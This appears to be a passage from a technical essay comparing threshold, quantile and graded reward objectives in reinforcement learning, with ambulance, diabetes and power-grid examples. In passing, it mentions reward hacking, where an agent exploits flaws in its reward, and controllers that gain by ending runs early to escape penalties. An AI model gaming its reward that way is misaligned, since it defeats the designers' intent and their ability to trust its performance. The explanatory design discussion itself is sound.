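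When rewards are not whole numbers, Xu and Mannor's method rounds them, which keeps the numbers small but weakens the guarantee. The method finds a policy that reaches the target V at least as often as any policy reaches V + ε, where ε is a chosen margin. In the earlier example with one step left, the safe action always reaches a target of 1, but no policy reaches 1.01 more than 10% of the time. With a margin of 0.01, the method would therefore guarantee only a 10% chance of reaching 1.

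Xu and Mannor also tested the method on a machine that deteriorates unless its owner pays to replace it. They calculated one policy to minimise the expected cost over 20 steps, and five others to maximise the chance of keeping the cost within a limit of 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. In 1,000 simulations of each policy, each of the five met its own limit more often than any other policy did. The choice of limit therefore affects behaviour here, as the choice of threshold did for individual calls.

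### Learning from rare successes

A learner that does not know the probabilities has another difficulty, because each run tells it only whether it succeeded. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that increases its expected reward. For a target, that direction is

∇P(G ≥ c) = E[1{G ≥ c} × the sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the run],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Each successful run makes its own actions more likely. A failed run contributes zero, whether it missed the target by a little or a lot.

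In many versions, the learner subtracts the batch's average reward, so failed runs make their actions less likely. This doesn't help if every run in the batch fails, because every reward then equals the average and the update is again zero. If the success rate is 1%, a batch of 100 independent runs has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no successes.

| Success rate | Batches of 100 runs with no success | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
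|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

An ambulance controller that is rewarded for each call learns from every call in a simulated fortnight. If it were rewarded only when the whole fortnight met a 90% target, it would get only one yes-or-no result from the same amount of simulation.

Farhi's experiments suggest that learning from binary rewards can be very slow. An untrained driver seldom crosses the whole grid on time, but the algorithm lets runs start at any junction with any time budget. Runs that start next to the destination with plenty of time succeed easily and supply the first useful estimates, which Q-learning then passes back to junctions farther away. Even so, learning took tens of millions of runs on a grid of only 25 junctions, and longer from the far corner than from the centre.

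Small updates slowed learning, as did rare success. Each update moved an estimate 0.01% of the way to its newly calculated value, so halving the gap to a fixed value would take about 7,000 updates. For larger grids, Farhi replaced the table of estimates with a neural network. Training took 44 minutes and 28.8 million steps for a 10-by-10 grid, and 16.5 hours and 800 million steps for a 60-by-60 grid.

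A learner can get more from each run by relabeling it with a different target, an idea best known from a 2017 method called hindsight experience replay. For example, a 23-minute trip fails with a 20-minute budget but would have succeeded with a 25-minute one. The learner can record both results because the traffic does not depend on the driver's budget. This gives it more successes to learn from without changing which policy is best for any given budget.

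Relabelling can make the learner overestimate an action's chance of success if it keeps only the targets that each run met. The risky action in the earlier example has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 2. If the learner labels each run only with the total it achieved, every run labelled with a target of 2 is a success, so the action appears to reach 2 every time. Checking each run against all the targets, including those it missed, avoids this error.

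Another approach is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. Liu and colleagues describe one form, potential-based shaping, as a guard against some cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), such as a rough guess at the probability of success from there. With no discounting, moving from s to s′ earns an extra Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is zero at the end of every run, these extras add up to −Φ(start), whatever the agent did.

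For example, a driver who starts with an estimated chance of 0.4 and reaches a junction with a chance of 0.7 immediately earns 0.3. The final total is 0.6 if the driver arrives on time and −0.4 otherwise, still a difference of 1. The driver gets useful feedback sooner, but the ranking of policies doesn't change, and the gambling and indifference remain.

Other bonuses can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.04 for each minute of driving, hoping to speed up learning. With 20 minutes left, the side streets score 1 − 18 × 0.04, or 0.28, and the motorway 0.9 − 14.8 × 0.04, or about 0.31. The trained driver would take the motorway and miss the deadline one day in ten.

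## Does maximising a quantile avoid these failures?

An agent with a fixed target gambles when the target is too hard and coasts when it is too easy. With a quantile objective, the designer doesn't have to guess a suitable target. The designer chooses how often the agent should succeed, and the agent looks for the highest return it can reach that often. Requiring success in nine runs out of ten discourages many gambles, but the objective gives no weight to how badly the tenth run goes.

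### Fixing the probability instead of the value

A threshold objective fixes the target c and maximises P(G ≥ c) for the return G. A quantile objective fixes a level α and looks for the largest c that satisfies

P(G ≥ c) ≥ 1 − α.

Gilbert and Weng (2016) prove in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* that if c* is the best quantile any policy can achieve, then a policy that maximises the chance of reaching c* also achieves that quantile. A quantile problem therefore becomes a threshold problem once c* is known.

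Their algorithm searches for that threshold. It picks a value of c, solves the MDP with a reward of one for finishing at c or above, and checks the resulting probability of success. It then lowers c if that probability is below 1 − α and raises it otherwise, in steps that shrink as the search goes on.

In the earlier choice between a safe return of 1 and a 10% chance of 2 (with a return of −10 otherwise), the agent's behaviour depends on the quantile level α. At α = 0.1, the agent must reach the threshold at least 90% of the time. It can reach 1 every time but 2 only 10% of the time, so the search settles on a threshold of 1 and the agent takes the safe return. At α = 0.95, a 5% chance of reaching the threshold is enough, so the search settles on 2 and the agent gambles.

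Solving the MDP again for every guess at the threshold would be slow. Gilbert and Weng's QQ-learning runs Q-learning and the threshold search together, changing the threshold slowly enough for the learned values to adjust. They tested it on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, in which a contestant answers up to 15 questions for rapidly growing prizes and can leave with the winnings at any point. A wrong answer loses everything above the last guaranteed sum. With α = 0.3, the threshold settled at about the fourth rank of the ordered final results, which the best policy could reach about 70% of the time, and a contestant trained this way gets no extra credit for prizes above that rank.

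### Losses beyond the chosen level

Suppose that a run returns 10, except for a bad result with probability p. Most of the later papers define the α-quantile as the smallest x for which P(G ≤ x) ≥ α. With α = 0.1, it takes these values:

| Chance of the bad result | Bad result | Mean return | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 9% | −1,000 | −80.9 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | −1,000 | −91 | −1,000 |

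When p is 9%, the quantile is 10, no matter how bad the worse result is. An agent maximising the quantile would therefore prefer a 9% chance of losing 1,000 and a 91% chance of gaining 10 to a certain return of 9.99. It would also prefer that gamble to one with a 10% chance of returning nothing and a 90% chance of returning 10.

The second defect is the jump between 9% and 10%. One extra percentage point of risk lowers the mean by 0.1 when the bad result is 0, but it lowers the quantile from 10 to 0. (Under Gilbert and Weng's definition, the fall comes as soon as p exceeds 10% rather than at 10% exactly.)

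A quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes. Gilbert and Weng see this as an advantage, because an agent can maximise a quantile even when people can only rank results as "excellent", "good" or "bad". But the same property causes the first defect, since making the worst outcome a hundred times worse does not change the quantile.

Because shorter response times are better, the corresponding objective is to minimise a high percentile. Of the two invented ambulance policies compared earlier, a controller minimising the 90th percentile would choose policy A, whose 90th percentile is 10 minutes, compared with 30 for policy B. But if policy B reached 91 patients in 7.5 minutes and left the other nine waiting for three hours, its 90th percentile would be 7.5 minutes, and the controller would switch to B.

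### Why the quantiles of successive rewards do not add

Q-learning can work with one number per action because expected rewards add up from step to step. Quantiles don't add up this way, and a large loss that is too rare to affect the quantile of one step can still lower the quantile of a whole run. Suppose a run consists of two independent steps, each returning 10 except for a 9% chance of −1,000. The 10% quantile of each step is 10, and the two add up to 20. But the chance that at least one step goes wrong is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so the 10% quantile of the total is −990.

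Li, Zhong and Brandeau found a way to calculate the best quantile by working backwards from the end of the run, in a framework they call the quantile MDP. In the form that Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, the method treats α as a budget of probability. The agent can let a share α of its runs fall short, and it divides this allowance among the states that might come next. If state s_i follows with probability p_i and receives the level α_i, the allocation must satisfy

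the sum of p_i × α_i ≤ α.

For each action, the recursion finds the allocation that maximises the lowest of the next states' quantiles, excluding any state with α_i = 1. The action's value is its immediate reward plus that quantile.

The agent writes off a state with a level of 1, since every run that passes through it is allowed to fall short. Suppose α is 10% and an action leads to a good state 95% of the time and a hopeless one 5% of the time. Writing off the hopeless state uses half of the 10% allowance, which leaves the good state with a level of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The agent then maximises its 5.3% quantile in the good state and has no reason to prefer any action in the hopeless one. The investor with a limit on the probability of loss wrote off the costliest states of the economy in much the same way.

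The agent therefore has to track its current level, just as an agent with a target has to track how much of the target remains. It also has to stick to its original plan, because resetting its level to 10% after every step would change the problem it is solving. Gilbert and Weng point out that the best plan for a whole run may not be the best plan for the rest of it, and they have the agent commit to the plan it made at the start. In a written-off state, however, a designer can add a tie-breaking rule, as for the late driver, without lowering the original quantile.

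### Following the gradient of a quantile

For larger problems, a learner can adjust the parameters θ of a neural network in whatever direction raises the quantile q. Let F(x; θ) be the probability that the return is at most x, and f(x; θ) its density. By definition, F(q; θ) = α. Changing θ moves q as well, and differentiating both sides gives

∇q = −∇F(q; θ) / f(q; θ).

The numerator measures how quickly the update reduces the chance of finishing at or below the current quantile. Dividing by the density converts that change in probability into a change in return. If an update cuts that chance by 0.01 and the density is 0.1, the quantile rises by about 0.1. If the density is 0.001, the same formula gives a rise of 10. So when few runs finish near the quantile, small errors in estimating the density or the probability cause large errors in the gradient. The jump in the earlier example is the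 extreme case, because no returns lie between 0 and 10.

The formula also shows which ambulance calls would benefit. Suppose again that each response time is an expected value m_i plus noise with density g. Saving a minute on call i lowers the percentile q by

g(q − m_i) / (the sum of g(q − m_j) over all calls j).

If the 90th percentile is 14 minutes and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, saving a minute for a patient with an expected wait of 14 minutes counts 90 times as much as saving one for a patient with an expected wait of 8 minutes. This is better for the first patient than an eight-minute threshold, which gives that minute almost no weight. But a patient with an expected wait of 30 minutes still gets almost no weight.

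Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, avoid dividing by the density. Since a density is never negative, −∇F(q; θ) points in the same direction as the full gradient, and their algorithm, QPO, follows that direction. After each run it makes two updates. The first corrects the estimate of the quantile:

q ← q + b × (α − 1{G ≤ q}),

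where b is a step size. At α = 0.1, a run that finishes above q raises the estimate by 0.1b, and a run at or below q lowers it by 0.9b. These movements balance when one run in ten finishes at or below q. The second update makes the actions of a run less likely if the run finished at or below q, and otherwise leaves the policy alone.

The estimate of q takes larger steps than the policy, so it can track the quantile of the current policy. QQ-learning instead updates the threshold slowly and the policy quickly, to find the best policy at each threshold.

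On average, QPO updates its policy in the same way as a learner rewarded for finishing above q, because penalising failures by one and rewarding successes by one differ only by a constant. QPO therefore uses, in effect, a threshold reward with a moving threshold, and it penalises a run that finishes just below q as much as one that loses 1,000.

Jiang and colleagues prove that QPO converges to the best policy if the quantile is a smooth function of the parameters with a single peak. (The theorem is stated for a "strictly convex" function, but maximisation needs a "strictly concave" one.) Neural networks rarely satisfy this condition, and without it the algorithm may stop at a local peak. The convergence rates also assume that the density near the quantile stays above some positive minimum. The policy update doesn't use the density, but a low density still makes the quantile estimate noisier,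 because their central limit theorem implies that the estimate's variance is proportional to 1/f(q), where f(q) is the density at the quantile. An earlier version of the method, in Jiang, Hu and Peng's *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), divided by an estimated density to learn faster.

QPO updates its policy only once per run. A variant, QPPO, makes several updates from different portions of the same run and limits how far each can move the policy. This limit comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for maximising the mean return.

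The 2023 paper compares QPPO with PPO on simulated stock control, where an agent decides how much to reorder over 50 periods. The table gives profits over 1,000 test runs for three patterns of customer demand.

| Demand | 10% quantile, PPO | 10% quantile, QPPO | Mean, PPO | Mean, QPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 105.93 | 109.45 | 131.55 | 130.81 |
| With sudden jumps | 136.71 | 155.28 | 166.44 | 165.50 |
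| Periodic | 142.40 | 148.56 | 160.49 | 158.81 |

QPPO raised the 10% quantile by 3% to 14% and lowered the mean by about 1% or less. In a separate investment task, the PPO policy invested everything in the asset with the highest expected return, and its 10% quantile fell as training went on. The QPPO policy bought assets whose prices tended to move in opposite directions, which made its returns much less variable.

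These improvements in the lower part of the distribution are real, and they probably extend below the 10% level. If returns are roughly normal, the 10% quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and the 1% quantile 2.33 below, so reducing the spread raises both. But the investment task has no rare crash that could make the worst tenth of returns much worse without lowering the 10% quantile. So the results show how QPPO performs when the far tail follows the rest of the distribution, which is when a quantile is safest to use.

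### What a learner needs to know about the margin

Two recent papers analyse an agent's regret while it learns unknown probabilities. Regret is the sum, over all runs, of the gap between the best achievable quantile and the quantile of the policy the agent used. If regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, T, the average gap shrinks towards zero.

The first algorithm is UCB-QRL, which Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues published in November 2025. After each run, it considers all models of the environment consistent with the data so far and picks the policy with the highest quantile under the most favourable model. The analysis assumes that returns are discrete, with the cumulative probability jumping by at least κ at every quantile. Some positive κ always exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are not random, but it can be very small.

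With S states, A actions and H steps per run, the regret bound is of the order

(2/κ)^(H+1) × H × √(SATH),

apart from a logarithmic factor. The square root of T means that the agent eventually learns, but the first factor grows exponentially with the length of the run. With κ = 0.1 and ten steps, it is about 2 × 10^14, and the bound tells us nothing useful until the agent has completed more than 10^28 runs.

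κ can also be a poor measure of how stable a quantile is. In the earlier example with a 9% chance of a zero return, the smaller jump is 0.09, which looks large enough. The proof relies on the claim that a quantile changes by at most 2/κ times the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. That distance is the least total movement, counted as probability times distance moved, needed to turn one distribution into the other. Raising p from 9% to 10% moves 0.01 of probability by 10 units, a distance of 0.1. The claim would then limit the change in the quantile to about 2.2, but it falls by 10. The regret bound therefore seems to need a stronger assumption, about how close the chosen level is to the edge of a jump.

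*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) defines ρ as the smallest value, across policies, of α minus the probability of finishing strictly below the quantile. In the example, ρ is 0.10 − 0.09, or 0.01.

Their August 2026 algorithm, UCB-BQRL, also replaces the quantile with an average of the quantiles from α − β to α, where β is the width of a buffer. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.02, the example changes as follows:

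| Chance of the bad result | Exact quantile | Smoothed, bad result 0 | Smoothed, bad result −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9% | 10 | 5 | −495 |
| 10% | The bad result | 0 | −1,000 |

Smoothing replaces the jump with a slope and makes the size of the loss matter inside the buffer. An 8% chance of losing 1,000 still has no effect on the objective. Widening the buffer to β = α would make the objective the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, which is conditional value-at-risk.

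UCB-BQRL starts with that widest buffer and gradually narrows it, setting β = α / log(e + t) after t runs. Once β is no larger than ρ, the smoothed and exact quantiles agree for every policy. The smoothing is meant to make learning stable, and its extra emphasis on large losses gradually disappears as the buffer narrows.

The new bound has no factor exponential in the number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is the sum of a fixed term of about 2H × exp(α/ρ) and a term that grows as (H²/α) × √(SAT). The fixed term accounts for the runs before the buffer is narrow enough. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, that takes about 22,000 runs, but with ρ = 0.001 it would take more than 10^43.

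A sensitive quantile is hard to learn by any method. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm there is a task with only two states in which the expected regret is at least a constant times (H/ρ) × √(AT), once T is large enough. Halving ρ therefore doubles this lower bound. In these tasks, a small change in the probabilities switches the quantile between 0 and H − 1.

Smoothing the quantile doesn't make it easy to compute either. Deciding whether a quantile is below a given value is PP-hard for both the exact and smoothed versions, even for one fixed policy in a two-state task. PP is a class of problems that contains NP, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

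### A higher quantile with a worse tail

The 2026 paper tests its algorithm, UCB-BQRL, on a seller who receives an offer between 0 and 24 in each of ten periods and can accept it or wait for a new one. The first offer is always 5, and every value is equally likely after that. Over 2,000 training runs, the accumulated gap from an approximate best median was 1.15 for UCB-BQRL and 9.13 for UCBVI, a similar algorithm that maximises the mean. At the 90% level, the gaps were 0.79 and 2.79. At the 10% level, which is most relevant to protecting the tail, the paper compares mean returns instead, and UCBVI did better.

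The exact planning method was too slow for this task, so the experiment used a shortcut that applies the same quantile level afresh in every period. At the 10% level, the published policy would accept an opening offer of 14 or more. We calculated how much this shortcut lowers the 10% quantile. A seller who holds out for 19 until the last period fails only if all nine new offers are lower, which happens with probability (19/25)^9, or 8.5%. Because this is below 10%, that seller's 10% quantile is 19, the highest possible. Using the shortcut with the true probabilities gives the same rule for the opening offer as the published policy, but a 10% quantile of only 13.

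| Seller | 10% quantile | Average of the worst 10% | Chance of selling for 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out for 19 until the last period | 19 | 10.5 | 2.7% |
| Resets the 10% level in every period | 13 | 11.8 | 0.03% |

The first seller achieves a much higher value of the chosen quantile, but does so by turning down good offers late in the game, and is almost 90 times as likely as the second seller to end up with 5 or less. The second seller lowers the asking price as time runs out, so bad luck does less damage, and this policy has the better tail even though it does not maximise the quantile.

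Maximising a low quantile therefore protects outcomes only down to that quantile. At 10%, the agent must get a good result in about nine runs out of ten. This is a stronger demand than beating an arbitrary threshold and rules out most desperate gambles, but the agent can still sacrifice the remaining tenth of runs to meet it. Lowering the level to 1% shrinks the share it can sacrifice but slows learning. QPO would change its policy after only about one run in a hundred, and the part of UCB-BQRL's bound that grows with T would become ten times larger.

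Even then, where ambulance calls can queue, minimising the 99th percentile sets no limit on how long the last patient in every hundred waits.

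## Can a graded reward replace the threshold?

Once a call is certain to be late, a faster response does not increase a threshold reward. An obvious fix is to also subtract a penalty for every late minute. This produces a graded reward, which varies with the size of the outcome on at least one side of the threshold. How well it limits bad tail outcomes depends on its shape and on the size of the penalty per late minute relative to the reward for a success.

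### The price of a late minute

The simplest version scores each call as

1{T ≤ τ} − β × max(T − τ, 0),

where β is the penalty for each minute of lateness. The average over all calls is coverage minus β times the mean lateness. Of the two invented ambulance policies from the opening section, A scores 0.80 − 0.4β and B scores 0.85 − 3.3β. The scores are equal when

β = 0.05 / 2.9 ≈ 0.017 per minute.

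The controller still chooses B when β is below the switching point, and chooses A when β is above it. At the switching point, one more on-time arrival offsets 58 minutes of extra lateness, so a city that would not accept that trade needs a larger β.

The penalty also moves effort towards very late calls. In the earlier example with uncertain response times, a minute saved on an expected wait of 8 minutes was worth almost forty times as much as one saved on an expected wait of 14. With β at 0.017, that ratio falls to about nine.

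However, a linear penalty doesn't stop the controller from concentrating lateness on a few people. In the earlier example of five districts and ten units of effort, every allocation left the same total lateness, so the penalty is the same for all of them. Coverage therefore still determines the allocation, and the fifth district stays 8 minutes late however large β is. The penalty does help when there are 12 units, because sending the two spare units to the fifth district now increases the reward.

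The same problem arises in electricity networks. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) warns that cumulative penalties often hide the difference between long, minor breaches of a limit and rare, catastrophic ones. Likewise, sixty calls that are each a minute late add up to the same lateness as one call that is an hour late.

### Squared and capped penalties

Squaring the lateness makes each extra minute cost more than the one before. The fifth district then has a claim on the controller's effort, and the outcome depends on the weight:

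| Weight on squared lateness | Districts covered | Worst lateness (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.031 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.031 to 0.094 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.094 to 0.188 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.188 to 0.364 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 0.364 | 0 | 1.75 |

A weight below 0.031 does not change tail outcomes. If the weight is above 0.364, the controller no longer reaches even the last district within the threshold, leaving none covered, in exchange for cutting the worst lateness by a quarter of a minute.

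A weight that suits one service can be far too large for another. Policy B's late calls are 22 minutes late, so with a squared penalty the controller switches from B to A at a weight of 0.0007, about 1/45 of the lowest switching point in the table. Rare events can also dominate training. One call 172 minutes late adds as much squared lateness as 7,396 calls 2 minutes late.

A capped penalty avoids this by levelling off. If the penalty stops growing at 10 minutes of lateness, one extreme call can't outweigh all the others, and the controller switches from B to A at a linear weight of about 0.045. But a call that is already 10 minutes late can become three hours late with no added penalty, so the cap only moves the point after which the controller ignores further delay. If the cap is below 2 minutes 40 seconds, no weight makes the controller prefer A, because B has fewer late calls and the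 penalty barely reflects how much later they are.

The choice of penalty shape therefore implies a belief about how harm grows. A linear penalty fits harm that grows steadily, such as lost working time. A squared penalty fits harm that accelerates, and a capped penalty fits harm that eventually stops growing.

### Counting survivors instead of arrivals

For some emergencies, medical evidence can supply the shape. Erkut and colleagues replace coverage with a survival function, s(t), the probability that a patient in cardiac arrest survives to leave hospital if the response time is t minutes. One of the functions they review comes from a study by De Maio and colleagues in Ontario, Canada:

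s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t)).

| Response time | Chance of survival | Gain from arriving one minute sooner (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 12.0% | 3.1 |
| 9 min | 4.6% | 1.3 |
| 20 min | 0.27% | 0.08 |
| 30 min | 0.02% | 0.006 |

The curve has no jump at eight or nine minutes. If all 100 calls in the invented comparison were cardiac arrests, policy A would save about 8.3 patients and policy B about 5.6, even though B has better coverage.

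A planner using this objective chooses station sites to maximise the expected number of survivors, which is the sum of d_i × s(t_i), where d_i is the number of calls from place i and t_i is the response time from its nearest station. Erkut and colleagues tried this with data from 180 places in Edmonton and up to 16 stations. They took their survival curve from another study, which relates survival to the delays before a patient receives CPR and defibrillation. They simulated those delays, including the time before anyone calls for help, and averaged the results to get survival as a function of distance.

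The sites that maximised coverage produced up to 7.7% fewer survivors than the sites that maximised survival. The sites that minimised average distance did worse, with up to 23.5% fewer. Cutting a response from 20 minutes to 10 counts as a large gain in an average, but few patients survive at either time.

The coverage model also used extra stations badly. Going from eight stations to nine reduced the expected number of survivors. This can happen when the model covers distant areas that are just inside the limit, where the chance of survival is low. With 13 stations it covered the whole city, so a fourteenth could not increase coverage.

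The advantage of the survival objective almost disappeared in more realistic models. When response times were random, it raised the number of survivors by 0.9% on average and made no difference in half the cases. When ambulances could also be busy, the two objectives tied in 51 of 126 settings, survival did better in 43 and coverage did better in 32. (Coverage could do better because the solution method does not always find the best sites.) Random response times explain much of this because they turn coverage into a probability that falls gradually with distance, much as survival does, so the two objectives lead to similar sites.

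Erkut and colleagues also report that the simplest model chose identical sites under three different survival curves. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because one curve is exactly half of another, and halving every survival probability cannot change which sites are best.

A later simulation study, *Coverage, survivability or response time* (2016), compared three objectives for locating ambulances and found that maximising survivability gave the best results for both survival and coverage. The coverage result is surprising, because no other method could achieve higher simulated coverage than one that actually maximised it. The coverage objective was probably an approximation, or the search stopped before finding its best solution. In practice, then, maximising survival can work better than maximising coverage, even for a manager who reports only coverage. However, both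 studies concern where ambulances wait, and a dispatcher trained on survival could behave differently.

### Very late patients on a flat curve

A survival objective gives a controller little reward for reaching a patient sooner when the response is already very late. On the Ontario curve, responding a minute sooner raises the chance of survival more than 500 times as much when the response would take 5 minutes as when it would take 30. If the 15 patients whom policy B reaches late waited three hours instead of 30 minutes, the expected number of survivors would fall by only 0.003.

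The curve can also reward unequal waits. If two patients each wait 10 minutes, the expected number of survivors is 0.07. If one waits 5 minutes and the other 15, it is 0.13, so the controller nearly doubles its score by shortening one patient's wait and lengthening the other's.

Erkut and colleagues give an example, which they call pathological, with the same effect. Two towns are 18 minutes apart, and one has ten times as many calls as the other. With a nine-minute threshold, the best site for a single station is halfway between them. Replacing the threshold with a survival objective would move the station into the larger town and remove the smaller town's protection, doubling its wait. On the Ontario curve, the move raises expected survivors from about 0.5 to 3.4 for every 11 calls. Erkut and colleagues' own curve is much steeper, and the gain on it is more than 7,000-fold.

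A planner might accept that result for cardiac arrests alone, but chest pain, cardiac arrest and other heart problems together made up only 17.4% of the most urgent calls in Calgary, Canada, in 2004. A patient with a broken hip may survive a three-hour wait and still suffer badly from it. Survival curves are also least reliable for long waits. At long response times, one model that Erkut and colleagues review predicted no survivors where 3% to 20% of patients actually survived, while another predicted too many.

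A small linear penalty can restore the incentive to shorten long waits. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each minute of waiting raises the value of saving a minute by only about 3% at 5 minutes, but makes it about 18 times as large as before at 30 minutes. The designer then has to justify treating 1,000 minutes of waiting as equal to one life.

### Blood glucose needs unequal penalties

Controllers that deliver insulin to people with type 1 diabetes aim to keep blood glucose between two thresholds, 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Doctors judge these controllers mainly by time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between those limits. Time in range is a coverage measure that counts time instead of calls.

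Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, considered a reward of one inside the target range and zero outside it, which directly maximises time in range. They found that it gave the controller too little information about high readings and sometimes left it unable to lower glucose after meals. A fall from 300 to 220 mg/dL scores zero under this reward, even though it brings glucose closer to the range.

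A penalty proportional to the distance from the range would create a worse problem. A reading of 50 is 20 below the range, while a reading of 250 is 70 above it, so the controller would choose three hours at 50 over one hour at 250. Yet *Bayesian Optimization Assisted Meal Bolus Decision Based on Gaussian Processes Learning* (2021) describes the consequences of low glucose as immediate and more detrimental than those of temporarily high glucose. Clinical targets reflect this difference, allowing up to 25% of the time above the range but only 4% below it.

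One solution is to rescale glucose before penalising it. Kovatchev and colleagues developed a risk function that uses logarithms to stretch the low end of the glucose range. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) explains, a fall from 70 to 50 mg/dL then counts about as much as a rise from 180 to 250. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses the same risk measure and adds a penalty of 15,000 when predicted glucose is 39 mg/dL or lower.

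Other recent designs use a hand-set trade-off. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) penalizes time below 70 three times as heavily as the same time between 180 and 250, and time above 250 twice as heavily. These weights reflect how dangerous each band is, but a reading of 40 gets the same penalty as one of 65. The reward in *GUIDE* (2026) instead peaks at the middle of the target range and falls linearly towards each limit, with linear penalties beyond.

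*Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives results for four rewards in simulated patients:

| Reward | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Steps, with −10 for extreme readings | 75% |
| Steps, with every reward between −1 and 1 | 88% |
| Slopes outside the range, starting at −0.5 on both sides | 86% |
| Slopes starting at −0.6 on the low side and −0.4 on the high side | 93% |

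The best reward had both slopes and unequal penalties. But adding slopes alone slightly lowered the score, and the largest improvement came from shrinking the extreme penalties, which the designers did to make training more stable. Each reward has only one score, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Time in range also counts low and high readings as equal failures, so the scores don't show which reward best prevented dangerous lows.

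In simulation, the controller that Beolet and colleagues finally chose, trained on real patients' data, raised time in range from 69.9% to 74.4% and reduced time below 70 from 3.6% to 2.7% compared with the existing system. The safety improvement cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because a separate rule stopped all insulin whenever it predicted low glucose.

A controller penalized for every minute in a bad state can also gain by ending the run early, because it avoids the remaining penalties. The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops when glucose drops below 10 mg/dL. Its reward therefore includes a final penalty that grows with the time remaining, to make stopping early always worse.

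### Three penalty shapes for voltage

Electricity networks provide a more direct comparison of penalty shapes. Rooftop solar panels can push local voltages too high on sunny days, and heavy demand can pull them too low at night. The panels' inverters can counteract both effects by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which shifts the voltage without delivering energy.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained groups of controllers to keep every voltage v between 0.95 and 1.05 times its reference value. The penalty was the sum of a voltage term, averaged over all the buses (the network's connection points), and a term for using reactive power. The voltage term took one of three shapes: linear, |v − 1|; squared, (v − 1)²; or what they call a bowl, which is nearly flat around the reference value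 and steep outside the range.

They tested seven learning algorithms with each shape on three simulated networks. The table gives the median percentage of time steps in which every bus was within range.

| Control | Slope just outside the range | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 1 | 90.3% | 77.3% | 40.0% |
| Squared penalty | 0.1 | 75.0% | 67.1% | 51.1% |
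| Bowl penalty | 2 | 85.4% | 75.0% | 43.2% |
| No control | – | 70.6% | 37.9% | 32.1% |
| Droop control | – | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |

The linear penalty did best on the two smaller networks, and the squared penalty did best on the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest that gentler slopes make it easier for many controllers to adapt to one another. However, the best single result on the largest network, 77.7%, came from an algorithm trained with the linear penalty. The linear penalty also did best in most of the experiments in *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024), which used the same simulator.

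The comparison changes the voltage penalty's weight as well as its shape. At the edge of the range, the linear penalty is 0.05 and the squared one is 0.0025, twenty times smaller, while the penalty for reactive power stays the same. Controllers with the squared penalty may have done worse on the small networks because voltage had less weight in their reward. A fair test would tune the weight separately for each shape.

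Grading within the range also has a drawback. The linear penalty keeps pushing voltages towards the reference value even when they are already safe, and on the 141-bus network it led to the highest power losses. Similarly, an ambulance reward that gave credit for every minute saved inside the threshold would lead the controller to speed up responses that already meet it. This is wasteful unless a faster response is better for the patient, as it is in a cardiac arrest.

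None of the three shapes is a plain threshold, so these results can't show whether a graded reward beats one. They are also weak evidence about the tail. Droop control, a simple rule that adjusts each inverter according to its local voltage, kept every bus in range on the smallest network. Yet its recorded voltage drop beyond the range is larger than that of every learned controller, which suggests that the paper did not measure deviations consistently. Droop control's success also shows that changing the reward is no substitute for a good control rule, although droop control benefits from reacting much faster than the learned controllers.

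More recent work still uses both violation counts and graded penalties. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of test problems, rewards low power losses and applies a separate penalty for each bus outside the voltage range, no matter how far outside. It notes that reducing losses often pushes voltages towards the limits. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that grows linearly outside the range, and also penalises battery power. (The printed formula measures distance from the upper limit, but the middle of the range seems to be meant.) The voltage penalty is zero just inside the limit, so the controller keeps a safety margin only if voltages are expected to vary.

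Designers can also adjust the weight during training, raising it when violations are frequent. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) does this for vehicle charging and reports about 45% fewer voltage violations than other methods. Its controller also processes past observations in a new way, so the adaptive weight may account for only part of the improvement.

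### When a plain threshold is right

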